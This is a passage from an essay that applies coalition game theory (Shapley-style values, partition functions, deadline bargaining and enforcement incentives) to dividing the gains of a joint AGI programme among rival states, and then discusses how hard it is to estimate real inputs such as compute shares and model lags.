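| A, B and C | There are no outsiders | 100 |

These are the numbers used to calculate the merged-outsiders value, so A gets 54.67 and B and C get 22.67 each. If B and C instead broke the tie in A's favour, A alone would be worth 40, and the shares would be 61.33 for A and 19.33 each for B and C.

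The tie exists only because we assumed an even race has exactly a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. At 39%, B and C would earn 19.5 by merging and 20 by staying apart, so they would stay apart and A would get 61.33. At 41%, they would earn 20.5 by merging, so they would merge and A would get 54.67. No intelligence agency could estimate the chance of disaster that precisely.

The method works better when outsiders have a clear preference. In the variant used to test the core, B and C gain 16 by merging, so their merger is a sensible prediction. But the method then gives the merged-outsiders value, which is unstable in this variant, so a reasonable prediction about outsiders doesn't guarantee a stable division.

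### Bargaining against a deadline

In the procedures above, states negotiate about the full coalition from the start. McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, let coalitions grow by one merger at a time, as companies do through takeovers. Their deadline game has a fixed number of periods. In each period:

1. Chance picks two of the remaining negotiators and decides which of them makes an offer.
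2. The offer is a sum of money. If the other accepts, it takes the money and leaves the talks, and the buyer takes over everything it controlled.
3. If the other refuses, nothing changes.

After the last period, each remaining negotiator earns the worth of the programmes it controls, which depends on how the others have merged.

We can solve the three-state example by working backwards. Suppose one period is left and all three states are still separate. If A meets B, their merger adds 22. Whoever makes the offer keeps all of this, and each is equally likely to make it, so each gains 11 on average. The same is true if A meets C. B and C gain nothing by merging, but if they do, A's value drops to 20. A therefore expects 40.67 if B and C would merge when indifferent, or 47.33 if they wouldn't.

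With two periods left, B and C are no longer indifferent about merging. If they merge, their bloc and A will bargain as equals in the last period, and each side can expect 50. If they stay apart, B and C can expect only 13 each. They merge to strengthen their bargaining position, even though merging doesn't help them in the race itself.

| Periods left | A expects, if B and C merge when indifferent | A expects, if they stay apart when indifferent |
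|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 40.67 | 47.33 |
| 2 | 53.22 | 55.44 |
| 3 | 53.94 | 55.06 |
| 5 | 54.49 | 54.76 |
| Very many | 54.67 | 54.67 |

Each period after the second halves the remaining gap between A's expected payoff and the merged-outsiders value of 54.67, so in a long negotiation the tie hardly matters and A can expect that value. A's actual payoff still depends on which two players happen to meet first. If B and C do, A gets 50 and they expect 25 each. If A and B do, A expects 57, B expects 25 and C gets 18.

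McQuillin and Sugden prove that long deadline games lead to this value if no merger during the talks raises an outsider's expected share. The three-state example meets this condition, since A's expected share falls from 54.67 to 50 when B and C merge, and C's falls from 22.67 to 18 when A and B merge.

Negative externalities alone don't guarantee that bargaining would lead to these divisions. Suppose the full coalition were worth 140 and all other numbers stayed the same. The last state to join would then get half of a very large final gain, so each state would want the other two to merge first. All three would refuse every offer until only two periods were left. The full coalition would still form, but A would expect 66.56 or 68.78, depending on how B and C broke their tie, rather than its merged-outsiders value of 68.

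One might object that an AGI race would continue while governments negotiate. The deadline game is based on a procedure by Faruk Gul, which has no deadline and lets coalitions earn money during the negotiations. McQuillin and Sugden show that Gul's procedure leads to the same value under the same condition, provided that players don't change their strategies over time and lose almost nothing from delay. In an AGI race, players could lose a great deal from a delay of a few months.

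*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Ray and Vohra, 2025) counts a coalition's threats only if the coalition would carry them out. It builds on John Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If no agreement means that all three states stay separate, this gives A 53.33 and B and C 23.33 each. The 72 that A and one partner could earn together doesn't change this division, because the division already gives them 76.67 between them.

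### Talks that stop short of the full coalition

All of these procedures bring the three states together in the original example. Eric Maskin argued in his 2003 presidential address to the Econometric Society that when externalities are positive, bargaining can stop before everyone has joined. In *How can cooperative game theory be made more relevant to economics*, he suggests that economists may prefer other kinds of game theory partly because the characteristic function leaves out externalities.

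*Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (De Clippel and Serrano, 2008) describes Maskin's procedure. The players arrive in a fixed order. The first player offers the second a payment for the right to represent it. If the second accepts, the first makes the third an offer on behalf of both. If the second refuses, the two compete for the third, who can accept either offer or stay alone. The winner pays about as much as the loser would have been willing to pay, as in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

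In the public-good example, where three players earn 24 together and a player who stays out gets 9, this procedure never produces the full coalition. Suppose player 1 goes first. If player 2 refuses to join, it can outbid player 1 for player 3, pay 4, and keep 10 of the 14 that players 2 and 3 earn together. Player 1 would therefore have to pay player 2 at least 10. Player 3 would then demand 9, which it could get by staying out. That would leave player 1 with 5, so it prefers to let the other two form a pair and take its own 9. In the other five orders, two players also form a pair and the third stays out.

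The same procedure does unite the three states. If the order is A, B, C, then B knows that if it refuses, A will outbid it for C and leave it with 8. B therefore accepts 8 from A, and C then accepts 8 as well.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 84 | 8 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 84 | 8 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 32 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 8 | 32 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 72 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 8 | 72 |
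| Average | 54.67 | 22.67 | 22.67 |

The average again equals the merged-outsiders value, but the individual rows differ widely. A gets 84 if it opens the talks and 20 if B and C have formed a coalition before it arrives, so it would have good reason to start negotiating early.

Maskin proved that three players form the full coalition when externalities are negative or absent. De Clippel and Serrano show that this result doesn't extend to four players. In their example, players a, b, c and d earn 120 together, and no coalition affects any other. As pairs, b and c earn 100, and a and d earn 10. If the players arrive in alphabetical order, these two pairs form and earn 10 less in total than the full coalition would. To bring everyone together, a would have to pay 100 to b and then 29 to c, who could otherwise team up with d, and these payments exceed the 120 available. Adding small negative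 externalities to the example doesn't change the outcome.

De Clippel and Serrano also argue that players may choose whom to negotiate with before they discuss money. Suppose three players earn 18 together, the pairs earn 16, 14 and 12, and a player alone earns nothing. The Shapley value gives them 7, 6 and 5, but the two who earn 16 as a pair could exclude the third and get 8 each. This game has no externalities, so externalities are only one possible reason for talks to stop before all the players agree.

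In the three-state example, B might be tempted to do the same. If A and B negotiated without C, the Shapley value would give them 51 and 21. B would get only 19.67 in the full coalition under the externality-free value, so it would prefer to leave C out. A would refuse, since it would get 60.67 in the full coalition. B would prefer the full coalition too if the formula gave more than 44% weight to a merger of outsiders, as the averaging and merged-outsiders values do.

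In the variant of the public-good example where only player 1 can benefit by staying out, the full coalition is everyone's first choice only if this weight is between 1/2 and 2/3. Below 1/2, player 1 would rather stay out. Above 2/3, player 1's share is so large that player 2 would rather negotiate with player 3 alone.

Ray and Vohra conclude that renegotiation after talks have stopped early restores efficiency under certain conditions, such as when there are no externalities, but not in general.

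### Agreements that nobody can enforce

These models all assume that players keep their promises. Macho-Stadler and colleagues note that bargaining models assume promised payments are enforceable or that players honour them anyway. Ray and Vohra deliberately leave enforcement out of their survey. A company that breaks a merger contract can be taken to court, but there may be no authority able to stop a government that secretly continues its AGI programme.

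Suppose the three states form the full coalition and agree to divide the proceeds by the externality-free value, which gives B 19.67%. B pretends to contribute its unit of resources but uses it to run its own programme. If the odds are the same as in an open race between 3 units and 1, B's secret programme is worth 8 and the joint project is worth 72. B also collects its share of the 72, which is 14.16, so it can expect 22.16, compared with 19.67 if it is honest.

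Under the merged-outsiders value, B would get 24.32 by cheating and 22.67 by being honest. B gains from cheating that nobody can detect whenever its share is below about 28.6%. No division in the core gives B more than 28%, so the states can't remove this incentive just by choosing a different stable division.

Even fairly weak monitoring would help, though. Suppose B loses its share of the joint project if the others catch it, but can continue its own programme. An 18% chance of detection is enough to deter B under the externality-free value, and just over 10% under the merged-outsiders value, because B has more to lose. A might therefore benefit from giving B and C larger shares if AI programmes are hard to inspect.

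A has no reason to cheat in the same way, because a secret programme of its own would lead to an evenly matched and very dangerous race. But B and C, like outsiders who have been promised a share of the benefits, have to trust A to pay them once AGI exists. A could pay them in advance, but under the merged-outsiders value it would have to pay 45.33 before the project had earned anything. It would then have to trust B and C not to take the money and restart their own programmes.

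## Can the numbers be filled in for real AGI programmes?

The three-state example has only ten worths, few enough to invent by hand. Real negotiators would have to estimate theirs, and the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of players:

| Players | Coalitions | Partitions | Embedded coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 37 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 151 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 562,595 |
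| 22 | 4,194,303 | about 4.5 quadrillion | about 40 quadrillion |

Mathematicians call the number of partitions of n players the nth Bell number. To find the fourth, take a state D and ask who shares its coalition. It could be all three other states (1 way), two of them (3 ways), one of them (3 ways) or none (1 way). That leaves 0, 1, 2 or 3 states over, which can organise themselves in 1, 1, 2 or 5 ways, so the total is

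1 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 15.

An embedded coalition is a partition with one of its coalitions marked, so we can count embedded coalitions by treating the mark as an extra player. Three states and a mark can be partitioned in 15 ways. In 5 of these the mark is in a group by itself, so no coalition is marked, and the other 10 are the embedded coalitions. For n players, the count is B(n+1) − B(n), where the Bell number B(n) is the number of ways to partition n players.

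### Shortcuts for large games

A short list of rules can sometimes replace a long list of worths. As Skibski explains, Ieong and Shoham devised such rules in 2005 for games without externalities, under the name marginal contribution nets, and later authors added conditions on the outsiders. Nine rules reproduce the whole three-state example:

| If the coalition contains | and an outside coalition contains | its worth changes by |
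|---|---|---|
| A | | +40 |
| B | | +10 |
| C | | +10 |
| A and B | | +22 |
| A and C | | +22 |
| A, B and C | | −4 |
| A | B and C | −20 |
| B | A and C | −2 |
| C | A and B | −2 |

For example, A alone gets 40 − 20 = 20 when B and C merge. Using nine rules instead of ten worths saves little for three states, but ten states could be described with only 415 rules: one for each state, one for each pair, and one for each state facing each pair of outsiders. This works only if larger coalitions have no effects beyond those of the pairs inside them.

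Short descriptions don't always make the shares easy to compute. Skibski studied two kinds of rules, the embedded kind used above and a more concise weighted kind. He also cites earlier results for a third format, partition decision trees:

| Value | Embedded rules | Weighted rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged-outsiders | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Externality-free | Fast | Hard | Fast |
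| Averaging | Hard | Hard | Fast |
| Hu and Yang | Hard | Hard | Fast |
| Myerson | Hard | Hard | Fast |

"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description. "Hard" means #P-complete, which is as difficult as any problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. Hard cases have no fast method unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

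The merged-outsiders value is easy to compute because it involves at most two coalitions at a time. Skibski turns each rule into a network whose points are groups of players, with a line between any two groups that the rule keeps apart. Finding the partitions that satisfy the rule then means colouring the network, one colour per coalition, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With only two colours, the colour of one point determines the colour of every point connected to it. The averaging value allows any number of colours, and Skibski proves that a fast way to compute it would also solve a counting problem known to be hard.

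Sampling avoids much of this difficulty if an approximate answer is good enough. Skibski and colleagues calculate how many random samples a given precision requires. To be 99% sure of an error no larger than ε, one needs about

6.6 × (largest contribution − smallest contribution)² / 4ε²

samples. In the three-state example, A contributes between 20 and 80, so about 5,900 samples would be enough to estimate its share to within 1 point. That is pointless for three states, which can join in only six orders. But the number of players doesn't appear in the formula, so a much larger game needs no more samples if contributions vary by the same amount. In a test with 12 players, 65,000 samples took 1.5 seconds and gave a largest error of 0.018, while an exact calculation took over 37 seconds.

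*Links Are Not Enough* (2026) estimates ordinary Shapley values for 80 economies from 120 random orders, based on how much each economy could add to the coherence of a treaty network. Ukraine gets 9% and Germany almost nothing. With so few orders, the standard error of Ukraine's share could be as high as 2.6 percentage points if a handful of them account for most of its contribution.

Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle to valuing an AGI coalition. Even a sampling program needs someone to supply the worth of every coalition it samples.

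### Herring and patents

Economists who apply these values usually derive the worths from a model with a few inputs. Liu, Lindroos and Sandal did this in 2016 for Norwegian spring-spawning herring, which migrate between the waters of several countries. They treated Norway, Russia and the remaining fishing countries as three players and used the externality-free value to divide the gains. Macho-Stadler and colleagues report their finding that a stable full coalition is more likely when the players differ more in how efficiently they fish. A coalition of unequal players has more to gain because it can leave most of the fishing to whoever does it most cheaply.

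Many of the inputs to this model were measurable. Biologists had decades of records on the size and movements of the herring stock, and the countries had agreed on quotas of 61% for Norway, 15% for Iceland, 13% for Russia, 6% for the European Union and 5% for the Faroe Islands. The records also showed that the herring stay in Norwegian waters when the stock is small enough. This gave Norway bargaining power, because it could in principle fish the stock down until only Norway had access to the remaining herring. In the model, doing so is attractive only if Norway cares little about future catches.

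Liu and colleagues still had to choose some numbers. They set one country's fishing cost at a level that generally made fishing profitable, varied the other costs relative to it, and reported the resulting outcomes. They also chose the list of players. *The Norwegian spring-spawning herring fishery* models the same stock with five players, which raises the number of embedded coalitions from 10 to 151. It finds that unrestrained competition would almost exhaust the stock very quickly.

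*The private value of a patent* (Jelnov and Tauman, 2009) needed no data. It models an inventor who has patented a cheaper way of making a product but doesn't make the product. The firms that do make it compete as in Cournot's model, and only those in a coalition with the inventor can use the invention. A coalition's worth is the total profit of its active firms, which follows from the demand for the product and the firms' costs.

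As the number of firms grows, the inventor's Shapley value approaches what the inventor would earn with all the bargaining power. The intuition is that the inventor can do without any one of many interchangeable firms. Jelnov and Tauman prove a similar result for a game that takes into account every partition of the outsiders, using an extension of the Shapley value that Macho-Stadler and colleagues identify as the averaging value. Applying the theorem to a real industry would require estimates of demand, costs and the saving from the patent. Prices and company accounts contain evidence of all three.

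Herring fleets go out every year and firms sell products every day, so an economist can compare a model's predictions with what happened and correct the model. But if the first country to build AGI wins a lasting advantage, there may be only one race, and its outcome will come too late to help anyone decide beforehand how to divide the gains.

There appears to be no published partition-function analysis of a coalition of AGI programmes. Theorists are still developing the general method, as in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, and most models of AI races have either two players or identical ones. Anyone filling in the numbers would first have to list the players.

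### Who are the players?

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count a country as a host of frontier AI if a developer based there has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold in Californian law. Only the United States and China meet this strict definition. Estimates of the computing used by Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada put both companies below the threshold. With only two players, a characteristic function would be enough.

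A broader definition of the players quickly makes the game unmanageable. If all twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues call middle powers joined the two frontier hosts, there would be about 40 quadrillion embedded coalitions. Most of these jurisdictions have no large AI programme, but they matter as markets and regulators, and some control supplies that the leaders need.

One could group the smaller players into blocs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* combines the G7 countries and the whole European Union with South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel, and compares this "G7+" group with China. It considers scenarios in which the group holds together and others in which it fragments. China's worth could depend on which of these happens, and treating the group as a single player from the start would assume that it holds together.

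Companies could also be players. Several American companies compete to build frontier models, so treating the United States as one player assumes that its government could make them act together. Rhodium Group points out that American dominance in advanced AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers, some of which are the only suppliers of certain equipment or materials.

A variant of the three-state example shows how much the list of players can matter. Suppose that A's programme runs on chips from a supplier that sells to nobody else, and that neither A nor the supplier can compete without the other. If they count as one player, nothing changes. If they count as two, their combined share drops sharply:

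| Value | A and its supplier as one player | As two players, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 60.67 | 24 |
| Merged-outsiders | 54.67 | 38 |

The drop is largest under the externality-free value because that value is calculated as if outsiders stay apart. When B and C form a coalition, A and its supplier are outsiders, so A has no chips and B and C have no rival. Their worth as a pair rises from 20 to 100. That figure makes sense if the supplier might refuse to sell to A, but not if A's government could order it to deliver.

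In this variant, the supplier and A get equal shares because each is useless without the other. A supplier that many programmes needed would be in a stronger position, closer to that of Jelnov and Tauman's inventor.

Negotiations on other subjects can complicate the game further. Macho-Stadler and colleagues mention countries that bargain over trade and the environment at the same time, where a coalition's gains on one issue depend on who cooperates on the other. AI programmes are similarly linked to the supply of chips and raw materials. According to Rhodium Group, China could use its control of raw materials, magnets and batteries to hold back the deployment of AI in American robots and vehicles. With three states and two linked issues, each of the 10 embedded coalitions on one issue needs a worth for each of the 5 partitions on the other, which makes 50 worths per issue and 100 in total.

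### Measuring each side's strength

The best-documented input is computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for everyone else.

We can put these shares into the formula from the three-state example, treating the rest of the world as one player. The United States would have a 92% chance of winning against two separate rivals and an 87% chance if the rivals merged. If the shares weren't squared, its chance would be 72% in both cases. We can't tell from the data which version is right, so even with the best-measured input, the estimates differ by up to 20 points.

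Figures like these also go out of date quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If growth had always been that fast, 60% of the capacity ever installed would have been added in the past year.

A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it. Rhodium Group describes Chinese companies renting computing power from foreign cloud providers and obtaining smuggled chips. If these companies had the use of 5 of the other countries' 18 percentage points, China's chance of winning against two separate rivals would rise from 1.8% to 4%. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. China's resources therefore depend partly on American decisions, whereas the three-state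 example treats each state's resources as fixed.

Another approach is to compare the models themselves. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese companies, and several analysts have measured how far they trail the best closed models:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. It had been 64 days behind when it came out a month earlier.
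- Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- An earlier LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests whose questions are secret.

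There is no established way to turn a lag into a chance of winning. As a rough attempt, suppose that a country that is some months behind has the resources the leader had that many months ago, and that these resources grow 2.5-fold per year. In a race between only the United States and China, the squared formula then gives these results:

| Evidence | US resources for each unit of Chinese resources | China's chance of winning |
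|---|---|---|
| Computing power received since 2022 | 7.2 | 2% |
| A lag of 10 months | 2.1 | 18% |
| A lag of 6.5 months | 1.6 | 27% |
| A lag of 4 months | 1.4 | 35% |
| A lag of 3 months | 1.3 | 39% |

China would be a negligible rival by one measure and nearly an equal by another. Part of the difference may be due to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Rhodium Group lists it among the ways Chinese developers make up for their lack of chips. Distillation helps a follower keep up but is less useful for overtaking, so a short lag may exaggerate China's chance of getting to AGI first. The measured lags may also be too short because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

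### The danger of the race and the size of the prize

Other inputs are guesses. Nobody has observed an AGI race, so there are no frequencies for estimating the chance of catastrophe. The race models covered earlier and the three-state example all assume a value for it.

We can at least work out how much each of these guesses matters. A's shares under the two values are

Externality-free = 33.33 + 30u + 16.67t − 16.67e

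Merged-outsiders = 33.33 + 26.67u.

Here t is the chance of avoiding disaster in a three-way race, u the chance in an uneven two-way race, and e the chance in an even two-way race. An error of 10 percentage points in u changes A's externality-free share by 3 points, while the same error in t or e changes it by 1.67. Under the merged-outsiders value, t and e make no difference. A merged B and C are exactly as strong as A in this example, so a change in e affects both sides' worths equally and cancels out.

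Each state's percentage share depends on the cost of a disaster relative to the value of the prize, and there is no good estimate of either. If AGI were worth twice as much and all costs scaled with it, every worth would double and the percentages would stay the same. But the cost of a disaster doesn't scale with the prize. With the prize held at 100, each additional 10 points that a disaster costs every state raises A's share by 2.67 under the externality-free value and by 1.33 under the merged-outsiders value. If a disaster would cost each state as much as the whole prize is worth, A's shares are 87.33 and 68, respectively.

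### How far errors carry into the shares

The Shapley formula for three players gives a state's solo worth a weight of one third, so an error of 9 in A's solo worth changes A's share by 3.

Errors can add up, because A's share depends on six worths besides that of the full coalition. If each of the six were off by 9 in the direction that lowers A's share, the share would be 12 points too low. If the errors were independent and typically about 9 in size, the share would typically be off by about 5 points.

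In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because the worths come from a common set of assumptions. It is more informative to change one assumption at a time and recalculate everything:

| Assumption | A's externality-free share | A's merged-outsiders share |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60.67 | 54.67 |
| Resources not squared | 51.67 | 46.67 |
| Resources cubed | 66.38 | 58.10 |
| Every race 10 points less safe | 57.67 | 52.00 |
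| Every race 10 points safer | 63.67 | 57.33 |
| A disaster costs each state 20 | 66.00 | 57.33 |
| A disaster costs each state 100 | 87.33 | 68.00 |

De Clippel and Serrano's limits on A's share, 54.67 to 60.67, cover only the disagreement about how to treat externalities and are calculated as if every worth were known. In the table, A's share ranges from 47 to 87. The much-debated choice between the two values changes A's share by 6 points in the original example, while the choice of exponent can change it by almost 15.

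None of the inputs is precise enough for an adviser to tell negotiators that A deserves 60.67%. A range would be more honest and more useful, because it would show which conclusions depend on guesses. A gets well over a third in every row, so no assumption in the table supports equal shares. But whether A should get more or less than half, which is its share of the computing resources, depends on the value and on whether pooled resources bring increasing returns. If negotiators could study only one question, they might learn more from studying those returns than from another estimate of how many chips each country has.

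A range also makes it harder for a state to profit from exaggeration. If the treaty used a single estimate, A would gain 3 points by persuading the others that it was worth 9 points more alone than it was, and B and C would gain from understating A's strength. With a range, each state would still argue for the end that suited it, but the others could see which assumption it was relying on.
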